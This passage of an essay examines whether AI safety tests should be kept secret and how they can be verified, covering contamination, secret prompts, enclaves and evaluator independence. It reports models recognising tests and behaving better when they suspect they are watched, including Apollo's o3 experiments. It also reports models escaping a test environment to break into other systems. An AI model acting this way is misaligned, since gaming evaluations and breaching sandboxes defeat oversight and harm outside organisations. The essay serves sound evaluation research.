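The vendor's 2.0% allows the same separation if the vendor publishes its 500 answers and their grades. Suppose a second lab regrades them and finds 25 harmful answers instead of 10. The lab and the vendor can list the answers they graded differently and check each against the rubric. If the rubric clearly covers an answer, one of them has made a mistake and can correct it. But the lab may have used a different rubric, perhaps one that, unlike AILuminate's, counts inaccurate medical advice as harmful. Then both counts can be right, and rerunning the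 test won't make them agree. A hospital choosing a chatbot would probably want the lab's rubric, while a company that needs spreadsheet help might reasonably accept the vendor's.

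## Reasons for keeping a test secret

Publishing the 500 prompts lets a hospital see whether they suit its needs, but it also lets the chatbot's developer prepare for them. Vendors have several other reasons for keeping a test secret, some of which also protect buyers. Most of these reasons justify hiding little more than the test items.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

The best-known case of cheating on a published test is Volkswagen's. US rules limit diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, and carmakers certify their models by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the government's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software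 to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When it detected a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on, and in normal driving it made them less effective. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues argue that regulators had created the opportunity by relying on standardised tests that treated the car as a black box.

A team at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by fitting portable analysers to three diesel cars and driving them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid for the work, awarding about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The 2014 report labels the cars A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions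 from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens. The third was evidently the BMW that Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, says met the targets.

| Car | Official laboratory cycle (limit 0.043 g of NOx per km) | Road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
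| C (BMW) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The laboratory figures come from California's test facility, which ran the official cycle five times on the two Volkswagens. Both passed easily, so repeating the official test gave the same wrong result. In side-by-side laboratory tests of car B, the portable analyser gave slightly lower NOx readings than the facility's instruments, so it was not overstating emissions.

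Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, but regulators followed up. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a recall would fix it. In September 2015 it admitted that it had installed the cheating software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists about 590,000 affected cars in the United States and reports that Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

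The Volkswagen case is strong evidence for secrecy. Volkswagen knew what its cars had to recognise because the emissions test was public, and neither the carmakers' required follow-up tests nor the EPA's spot checks revealed the cheating. An AI developer could do much the same with a version of its model built to recognise the vendor's 500 prompts.

But the West Virginia team also depended on the published NOx limit. On the road, car A emitted roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams of NOx per kilometre, and without a public limit in the same units, nobody could have said whether that was too much. Besides the limit, the team needed only the cars and the analysers, not Volkswagen's code or permission.

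The EPA responded by hiding only what Volkswagen had exploited. Its letter to carmakers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), announced that the agency might add other driving cycles to the standard ones. EPA official Christopher Grundler said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Good Morning America, *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*). The emissions limit stayed public, and the extra cycles had to represent driving that could reasonably be expected in normal use, which protects carmakers from an unfair test. Secret prompts need a similar restriction, such as a public rubric listing the kinds of request they may contain.

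### Published items in the training data

A published test can also lose its value without anybody cheating. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include test items and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of new prompts but has learned safe answers to half of the vendor's 500 test prompts. The test will then report a harmful answer rate of 2.0%.

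Recent evidence of contamination is unusually direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, by giving each a test question and letting it keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote other questions and answers from the same test, although these were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. It even reproduced a typo, "examble", in one problem. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

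Only complete matches counted, so a high figure is strong evidence that the model trained on the test. A low figure is weaker evidence that it did not, because a model may have learned from items it does not reproduce. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This penalty is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

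SWE-bench Verified, the programming test whose settings changed between releases, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, all of which one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, a hidden check might require a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that had seen the solution could pass that check where a good programmer would fail, so contamination helped most on the worst problems.

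All of these tests measure ability, but safety prompts are probably at least as likely to end up in training data, because developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests and public collections are a convenient source of them. This training does make a chatbot safer on those requests, but its score doesn't necessarily apply to requests it has never seen.

### What held-out test items prevent and what they cost

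The usual remedy is to keep the items secret, as MLCommons does with the 12,000 official prompts of AILuminate. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model. Applied to a safety test, the routes are roughly these:

- The prompts themselves enter the training data. Holding them out prevents this.
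- The vendor wrote its secret prompts from public material, such as news reports of misuse, and the model trained on that material.
- The answer became public after the vendor wrote the item. This matters for forecasting questions but hardly at all for refusals.
- The prompts are new but follow a familiar pattern, such as asking for dangerous instructions "for a novel".
- An agent finds the answers during the test, perhaps by searching the web for the rubric.

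Angulo and colleagues recommend detecting the fourth problem by changing details that should not matter and reporting the scores with and without the changes. The fifth problem depends on the particular run, so a test's publisher cannot rule it out in advance. In July 2026, models taking a cyberattack test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether that breach gave them the answers.

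Comparing a chatbot's answers to old and new prompts can also reveal contamination. If it gives no harmful answers to 250 old prompts but 10 to 250 new ones of the same kind, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If both sets were equally likely to produce harmful answers, the chance that all ten would fall among the new prompts would be less than one in a thousand.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the questions. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is mostly private. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to a subset, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after OpenAI had announced its own score. In June 2026, after an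 internal review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12 (42% of the test in total), according to systems-analysis.ru. Few people who relied on the scores could have checked the problems before then.

The comparison with SWE-bench Verified supports openness less strongly than it might seem. The test's tasks were public from August 2024, but OpenAI, which had created the test, published its audit only in February 2026. Still, anyone could have carried out that audit and can now dispute it.

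*LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that a closed test does not stop a developer from privately trying many versions of a model and announcing the best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks and found that making them all private reduced gaming unevenly and made matters worse on three. This happened when the private items gave more weight to skills in which the models were already strong. The simulation did not establish whether any real benchmark has this problem, but it is a good reason to check that the public and private items measure the same thing.

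### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of several leading models has included speculation that they were being tested.

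A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When it removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages in a related experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research has an interest in these findings because it wants developers to give evaluators like itself more access, but the experiments measured the change in behaviour directly. Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect its suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8%.

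The risk that models will learn to recognize tests is the only reason for secrecy that also counts against publishing the method. If a vendor publishes a detailed account of how it builds its scenarios, later models may train on it and learn what a test looks like. The vendor could reasonably withhold the account until it has stopped using those scenarios.

But keeping the items secret does not make them realistic. A model that has never seen a prompt can still notice that the companies in it are fictional or that the temptation to misbehave is too convenient. Sending prompts that closely resemble real customers' requests through an ordinary account would probably help more. If the suspicion remains, a score of 2.0% describes how the chatbot behaves when it may think it is being watched. A vendor should state how it checked for this suspicion.

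### Dangerous material and trade secrets

Publishing some tests could hurt people outside the industry. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon covers the steps amateurs find hardest, and its answer key explains how to get past them. A cyberattack test may contain working attack code. A vendor cannot easily recall this material once it has spread, so even a small chance of misuse can outweigh the benefit of letting outsiders rerun the test.

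Only some details of a test are dangerous, however. A developer can still publish most of the details listed in the STREAM reporting standard, and show the dangerous ones to an independent body, without telling an attacker how to make anything harmful.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A testing company may have spent heavily on writing prompts and tuning a grader, and if rivals can copy both for free, fewer companies will pay to develop good tests. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of the computing systems that run AI models, faces a similar problem. Some companies may refuse to publish their detailed records because these reveal how they set up their machines. The benchmark can accept only their final figures, but then nobody can audit those figures.

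Trade secrecy is meant to protect a vendor from its competitors, which does not require hiding the test from everyone. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can inspect the prompts and the grader without passing them to a competitor, as defence experts have done with the DNA analysis software STRmix. A rival would probably gain little from knowing that the vendor ran its test once and counted 10 harmful answers out of 500. A vendor that calls its error rates or number of runs a trade secret is more likely trying to avoid embarrassment.

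### Test items as the key

Cryptographers faced a similar choice about what to keep secret. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. Many people know how a system works, so the method tends to leak, and replacing it is expensive. Publishing the method also lets outsiders find its weaknesses. Modern cryptography follows this principle, so NIST can publish every detail of the functions it approves.

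In a safety test, the method would be the rubric, the harness, the scoring rule and the way the vendor picks its items, and the key would be the particular 500 prompts. The EPA did something similar after 2015, when it used a public emissions limit and unannounced driving cycles.

But prompts make a poor key, because they are much harder to replace than a cryptographic key. Experts need time to write good ones. Prompts also become known through use. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service sends every prompt to the developer in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. To be safe, the vendor should treat each set of prompts as used up after one test.

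The more serious problem is that hiding prompts can hide their flaws. They can be ambiguous, harmless or all about the same danger, and a reader couldn't tell from the published method. Hiding a cryptographic key doesn't carry this risk because the key is just a random string. NIST avoids the problem by using random test inputs, but that approach requires calculating the correct result for each input, which nobody can do for a new prompt.

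Kerckhoffs's principle also fits the grader poorly. The grader is software, so under that principle the vendor should publish it, but MLCommons keeps its grader secret so that developers cannot use it as a filter. The vendor can instead publish the grader's error rates and let a reviewer try it on new examples.

A vendor that keeps its test secret can still get much of the benefit of publishing it. Suppose it writes 10,000 prompts, enough for 20 tests of 500 prompts each. It draws each set at random and publishes it with the answers and verdicts once it has retired those prompts. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the retired prompts, which should be typical of the rest because the draw was random. Any corrections will still be useful, though they will come a few months late, after some buyers have relied on the score.

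### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when some secrecy is unavoidable, developers who disclose less should be allowed to claim less. They wrote this rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, but a buyer or regulator could use it too. The table shows how the rule's three tiers apply to the 2.0% figure and to a bioweapons test.

| Tier | Who can examine the material | A claim about the chatbot | A claim from a bioweapons test |
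|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | "10 of these 500 answers were harmful" | Only about the harmless parts, such as a set of ordinary biology questions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | "2.0% on a secret set that a named reviewer has examined" | "Below our danger threshold under these conditions, in the judgement of a named institute" |
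| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | "Our own tests found few harmful answers", as background only | "We tested for this", with no conclusion about whether release is safe |

Developers would also have to list their safety claims and state the scope of each, including the version tested, the safeguards used and the uncertainty of the result. Reviewers could reject a developer's choice of tier. For the 2.0% figure, the vendor could put its rubric, code and retired prompts in the public tier and its current prompts in the controlled one. The criteria for controlled disclosure include misuse, security, privacy and legal risk, but not contamination. But the proposal lets a single reviewer handle large prompt sets and proprietary software that contain nothing dangerous, so the vendor's prompts would probably qualify.

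One of the five objections Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that dangerous material cannot be released. They reply that only the public tier requires release, and that medical ethics boards and software security teams already review sensitive material in confidence. This reply works well for a bioweapons question set that a government institute can read, but not where even confidential review is impossible. In those cases the rule weakens the claim, which seems right, although buyers may then get the least assurance about the most serious dangers.

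A confidential panel could leak secrets or become too friendly with the companies it reviews. The proposed safeguards include fixed terms, access logs and a ban on reviewing recent collaborators. Capacity may be a bigger problem, since the trial would cover at most five papers per cycle and each would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time. Approval can also conceal weak evidence. In an invented example, the panel accepts a claim, based on 2,400 prompts, that a model is below a danger threshold, although the AI grader disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample. At that rate, about 192 of the 2,400 verdicts would be in doubt, and nobody allowed for this when comparing the score with the threshold. A reader would need to know how far below the threshold the score was.

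Another objection is that a test under fixed conditions may not predict what happens after release. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede this and rely on the scope statement to disclose the uncertainty. A buyer who saw the 2.0% figure would at least know from the scope statement that the vendor had tested single questions in English with the safeguards on.

The remaining two objections are that AI companies do not need a conference's approval and that stricter rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the prestige of peer review. But their main example of irreproducible safety claims is the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and a conference has no power over the documents Anthropic published itself for that release. A large customer such as a hospital has more power, because it could write into its contract that it will treat any safety figure nobody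 outside the company has examined as background and will not count it towards the 3% cap.

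## Checking what cannot be shown

A hospital may demand that someone outside the company check a chatbot's safety figure, but the files needed for the check may be confidential. Suppose an independent vendor wrote the 500 prompts and won't show them to the chatbot's developer, who won't hand over the model. Cryptography and special hardware now let them run the test anyway and give outsiders evidence of which files the computer processed. That evidence doesn't show whether the files were any good.

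### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. In their notation, the model's owner M has private information P_M and the evaluator E has private information P_E. R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when these sets overlap in both directions:

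P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

The owner keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), design and training data secret, but the evaluator may need to know exactly which version it is testing, see the probability of each possible next token, or try the model without its safeguards. The evaluator keeps its prompts and scoring secret, but the owner wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, and the easiest way to do that is to watch the tests.

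Most outside evaluators test a model on its owner's servers, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify an owner's promise not to record the prompts. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of items and withheld their fully secret set.

One objection is that evaluators do better work when the developer can see what they are doing. After reading an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access to the model, although they might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew. Evaluators could also work with the developer on practice prompts, then run the secret ones without the developer watching.

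The simplest solution is an intermediary that both sides trust with their secrets. NIST plays roughly this role in its new testing programme, which runs volunteers' models in a closed environment. But a company may not want to give its most valuable file to anyone, and the public also has to trust the intermediary.

### Fixing the prompts and the model in advance

A company can use a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, to prove later that it hasn't changed a secret file. Before the test, the vendor adds a long random number to its file of 500 prompts, calculates the fingerprint and publishes it. When the vendor later reveals the file and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the fingerprints will differ if even a comma has changed. The random number prevents a developer who has guessed the prompts from confirming the guess. This method is called a hash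 commitment, and the developer can use it for the model file too.

A commitment stops the vendor from swapping prompts after it has seen the answers, but the vendor could still prepare 20 sets of prompts, publish a fingerprint of each and reveal only the set with the best score. The vendor should therefore number its commitments in a public log, and readers should be suspicious of any whose prompts it never reveals. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a commit-and-reveal scheme over a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. An ordinary log would probably work as well if enough people kept copies.

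Revealing the whole file uses up all 500 prompts, but a Merkle tree lets the vendor reveal only a few. The vendor fingerprints each prompt together with its own random number, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, which it publishes. To reveal a prompt later, it supplies the prompt, its random number and about nine other fingerprints, which are enough to recalculate the published one (2⁹ is 512). An outsider could then pick 30 prompts at random and ask to see them. If 10% of the 500 were flawed, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 30 were sound.

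### Software that outsiders can identify

A commitment shows that a file existed, but not that anyone used it. To learn which program ran the test, an outsider first needs a way to link a running program to readable source code.

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that a computer runs. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same fingerprint. *Double Blind Evals* points out that just one person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing a mismatch.

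The outsider also needs to know that a distant computer is really running that file. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the computer's own operator. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
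3. The chip and the software record a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads.
4. The outsider sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, which shows that the report is new, and the fingerprints.
5. The outsider compares the fingerprints with those from a reproducible build and uploads data only if they all match.

Computer scientists call the exchange of the signed report remote attestation. It requires users to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company. The chip maker could forge a report, and its lowest layers of software are closed. Enclaves have also had security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several known attacks, including ones that infer secrets from a chip's side effects. Because the report identifies the software version, users can at least refuse a machine with a known flaw. They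 also need to know where the machine is, because *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that these environments are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access.

### One sealed test from start to finish

The table applies these techniques to the 2.0% figure. It largely follows the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, in which an enclave loads the model and the test, runs them and signs the result.

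| Step | What outsiders then know | Whom they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor commits to the prompts, rubric, harness, grader and scoring rule | Nobody changed them afterwards | Whoever chose the prompts and wrote the grader |
| The developer commits to the model file and settings | The developer cannot swap the file unnoticed | The developer, for offering the version that customers will get |
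| Both sides build the enclave's software from published source | Which source code the fingerprint belongs to | Whoever reviewed that code for leaks and mistakes |
| The chip signs a report, and both sides check it | A genuine chip is running that software | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine |
| Both sides upload encrypted files, and the enclave checks their fingerprints | The test uses the committed files | The same people as in the two steps above |
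| The enclave runs the test and signs "10 of 500" together with all the fingerprints | These files produced this score | The grader's author, for its accuracy |
| The enclave enters the result in a public log | Nobody can quietly withdraw or alter it | Whoever keeps the log, unless others hold copies |

If a program produced a wrong score because it skips unreadable verdicts, an enclave would still sign that score. The signature also does not show whether the vendor had already run the same test 19 times. To reveal earlier runs, the enclave could add an entry to the log before each run, so that any unpublished run would appear as an entry with no matching result.

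Readers who distrust one chip maker could ask for a second run on another maker's hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues note that each additional type of enclave is another place from which the prompts or the weights could leak.

### Enclaves in practice

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. Their enclave could not use a graphics chip, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. At these speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take roughly 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. A vendor that tests each release once could easily accept an overnight run that costs less than $6.

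To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed each of its parameters to 4 bits. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The enclave can certify that the small model was made from the large one, but customers who use the large one need other evidence that the two behave alike. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. However, the compressed model also scored 2.0% and 1.7% in two set-ups without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in the model's answers, so a signed score shows the result of only one run, and another run could give a different score.

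Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves and remove most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, measured the remaining slowdown on Nvidia's B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight, although poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30 to 40%. They assumed the chips were secure and tested only their speed. All the chips were in one machine, whereas the largest models need several machines.

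The most ambitious trial used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google announced the trial in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own secret prompts. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried a similar test in 2024, but only with public material such as the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinated both trials.

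Each side had code to hide as well as data. OpenMined's software lets a company black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides have approved what they can see. In the Gemini trial, however, rewriting Google's software to fit the list would have taken too much work, so AVERI went ahead without being able to inspect all of it. *Double Blind Evals*, the trial's technical report, reports two more gaps. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs a private signing key. The trial also relied on a Google service to check the chip's report.

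Google, the developer from which AVERI was hiding the prompts, also owned the cloud. An enclave is supposed to keep data from the cloud company unless that company colludes with the chip maker. The trial therefore gives good reason to think that the prompts did not enter Google's training data by accident, but it is weaker evidence that Google could not have read them if it had been determined to. Isaac and colleagues nonetheless state flatly that Google cannot see them. Running a similar test on another company's cloud, with an independent check of the report, would remove two of these weaknesses.

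*Double Blind Evals* gives no score, running time or cost for the trial. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so the chip's signature apparently did not cover any final percentage. The report says legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck. Other evaluators will face the same work until somebody standardises it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

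A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't require an enclave, to prove what its model did. For example, a toy model might multiply its first input by a secret weight a, multiply its second by a secret weight b, and add the results. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. An auditor sends the inputs 3 and 5, and the developer returns 31. The answer alone does not reveal the weights, since both 2 and 5 and 7 and 2 would give 31. The proof shows the auditor that the developer's weights match the commitment and that 3a + 5b = 31, but reveals nothing more about a and b.

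A real model performs at least hundreds of millions of multiplications, and the auditor cannot repeat them without the weights. In this kind of system, the developer encodes the whole calculation as polynomials that satisfy a certain equation at every point only if each step is right. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is 10 million and the check picks a point at random from more than 10⁷⁰, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. The auditor can therefore check a short proof quickly, but the developer must do an enormous amount of work to create it.

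In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs for evaluations. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, proving one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need almost nine years to produce proofs for 500 answers of 200 tokens each, though many machines could share the work.

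Later systems are much faster. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides a model into its layers, proves each one separately and links the proofs with fingerprints. Wang estimates that a proof for one pass through GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes, or 2 minutes with 12 graphics chips. Both times are projections, because the largest complete layer Wang measured was a sixth as wide as GPT-2 Small's. Llama 3.1 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, so a proof of a full safety test on a commercial chatbot would still be very slow.

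These proofs also protect only one side, because the developer has to see a prompt to run the model on it. Wang says that *NanoZK* does not hide prompts from the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues make the same criticism of South and colleagues' system. A vendor with secret prompts would still need an enclave. A developer willing to be tested on public prompts could use a proof instead, so its customers would not have to trust a chip maker. It would also have to commit to the random numbers used to choose the chatbot's words. Otherwise, it could run the test many times and prove only the best run.

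South and colleagues concede that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a developer can choose 500 easy prompts and prove that its model scored perfectly on them.

### Whether customers get the tested model

A proof or a signed test applies only to the model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may have a commercial reason to swap versions, since a cautious model may do well in a safety test while a more permissive one sells better.

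The developer can serve customers from an enclave, the same kind of sealed hardware it used for the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the public log and does not start if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working service with a similar check, in which a loader compares the downloaded weights with fingerprints fixed in the attested software before the model can load.

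Some of this is already commercially available. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message). Including the system prompt is important because a developer could edit it to change how a chatbot behaves without changing the model's weights.

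South and colleagues suggest proving replies only when they are challenged, which takes less computation than proving every reply. The developer replies immediately and keeps a record, and a customer or auditor can later demand a proof that the committed model produced a particular reply. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, 29 randomly chosen challenges would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁹). The developer must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose. For large models, even 29 proofs may currently take too long.

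### Recorded tests and models in escrow

A developer could combine these techniques each time it releases a model, so that outsiders could check the safety case, its argument that the model is safe enough to release:

1. It gives every deployed version an identity fingerprint and includes it in the version's name.
2. It runs the tests in its safety report inside an enclave, which records complete transcripts, fingerprints the inputs and signs the record.
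3. It places a copy of the model in escrow, with a third party that will release it once a condition set in advance is met. The condition might be that public models already match it in every danger that the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the fingerprint and rerun the tests.

Developers could start publishing identity fingerprints now at almost no cost. A hospital that tested a chatbot in March would immediately see if it had a different version in June. The fingerprint has to cover the system prompt, safeguards and settings as well as the weights, so it may change every week, and the hospital would need to know which changes matter. The fingerprint is also only a label, so a dishonest developer could publish one model's fingerprint and run another. Customers would need attestation or challenges to verify it.

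The speeds on the B200 chips suggest that recording tests in an enclave is feasible for models that fit on one machine. Nobody has yet shown that it works across many machines, which the largest models require. If an agent uses the web during a test, the enclave can record what a website returned but cannot show that the website would give other users the same page.

Escrow needs little new technology. Without running the model, the third party can check that its copy's fingerprint matches the published one. To make theft harder, the developer can encrypt the copy and divide the key among five organisations, so that any three together can unlock the copy. Rerunning the tests would also require software that reproduces the original answers, for example by using a slower mode that fixes the order of calculations. It is much less clear whether a developer would agree to give up a valuable model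 on a fixed condition, or who would decide that public models had become equally dangerous.

The release may come years after the hospital has stopped using the chatbot. It could still deter developers from faking tests, because they would know that outsiders will eventually rerun them, though a distant penalty probably deters less than an immediate one. It might be easier to agree that the escrow holders will unlock the model only for a court or an accident investigator, who would rerun the disputed test in private. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to prove after a crash which model was driving and that it had passed its audit.

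## Who does the checking and on what terms

A test run on a sealed computer can show that a particular model gave harmful answers to 10 of 500 particular prompts, but somebody still has to choose the prompts, review the software and decide what the 2.0% means. A hospital that cannot do this itself relies on an outside evaluator, and the case for publishing a test depends on such an evaluator existing and being free to report what it finds. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), AI developers largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, because they hold the data, logs and models that an evaluation needs.

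### The parts of independence

An evaluator can have one kind of independence from a developer and lack another, so a buyer learns more by asking about each kind separately.

| Part | Question | How it could distort the 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Does either organisation own or govern the other? | The evaluator's owners profit when the chatbot sells |
| Payment | Who pays, and who decides whether to hire the evaluator again? | The evaluator gives a customer it hopes to keep the benefit of the doubt on borderline answers |
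| Method | Who picks the prompts, settings and grader? | The developer supplies 500 prompts that its chatbot handles well |
| Access | What can the evaluator see, and for how long? | The evaluator has three days and cannot tell whether customers get the same version |
| Publication | Can the developer block or edit the report? | The public sees the 2.0% but not the 6% from a second test |

Payment is probably the hardest problem to fix. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 per test and tests four of a developer's models each year. The contract can guarantee the fee whatever the result, but an evaluator that reports bad results still risks being replaced and losing $800,000 a year.

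The developer can also get a better score without pressuring anyone. Suppose three honest firms grade with different strictness and would report harmful-answer rates of 1.5%, 2.0% and 3.5% for the same chatbot. If a contract caps the rate at 3%, the developer can pass by avoiding the third firm.

Independence matters less when the evaluator publishes its graded answers, because critics can check them regardless of who paid for the test. If it publishes only a conclusion, readers have to rely on its skill and honesty.

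### Which outside assessments repeat a measurement

Developers hire outsiders for several purposes, and most of them do not involve repeating a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of leading AI developers, lists three functions:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining how it got from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
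- **Robustness:** the assessor examines the same safety claims with methods of its own, including attacks on the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists to design a test.

Confirmation is the only kind of assessment that repeats a measurement, and it does so only when the assessor reruns the tests. The Forum calls this "replication testing", but the ACM's term is reproducibility when the assessor uses the developer's prompts and scoring method.

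Assessors seldom rerun everything and usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Under a 3% cap, for example, a result of 2.0% deserves a rerun more than a result of 0.1%. The Forum reports that reruns often reveal mistakes in the original code, or scores that change with small differences in wording. A review of the method on paper would miss a program that skips verdicts it cannot read. But a rerun requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get.

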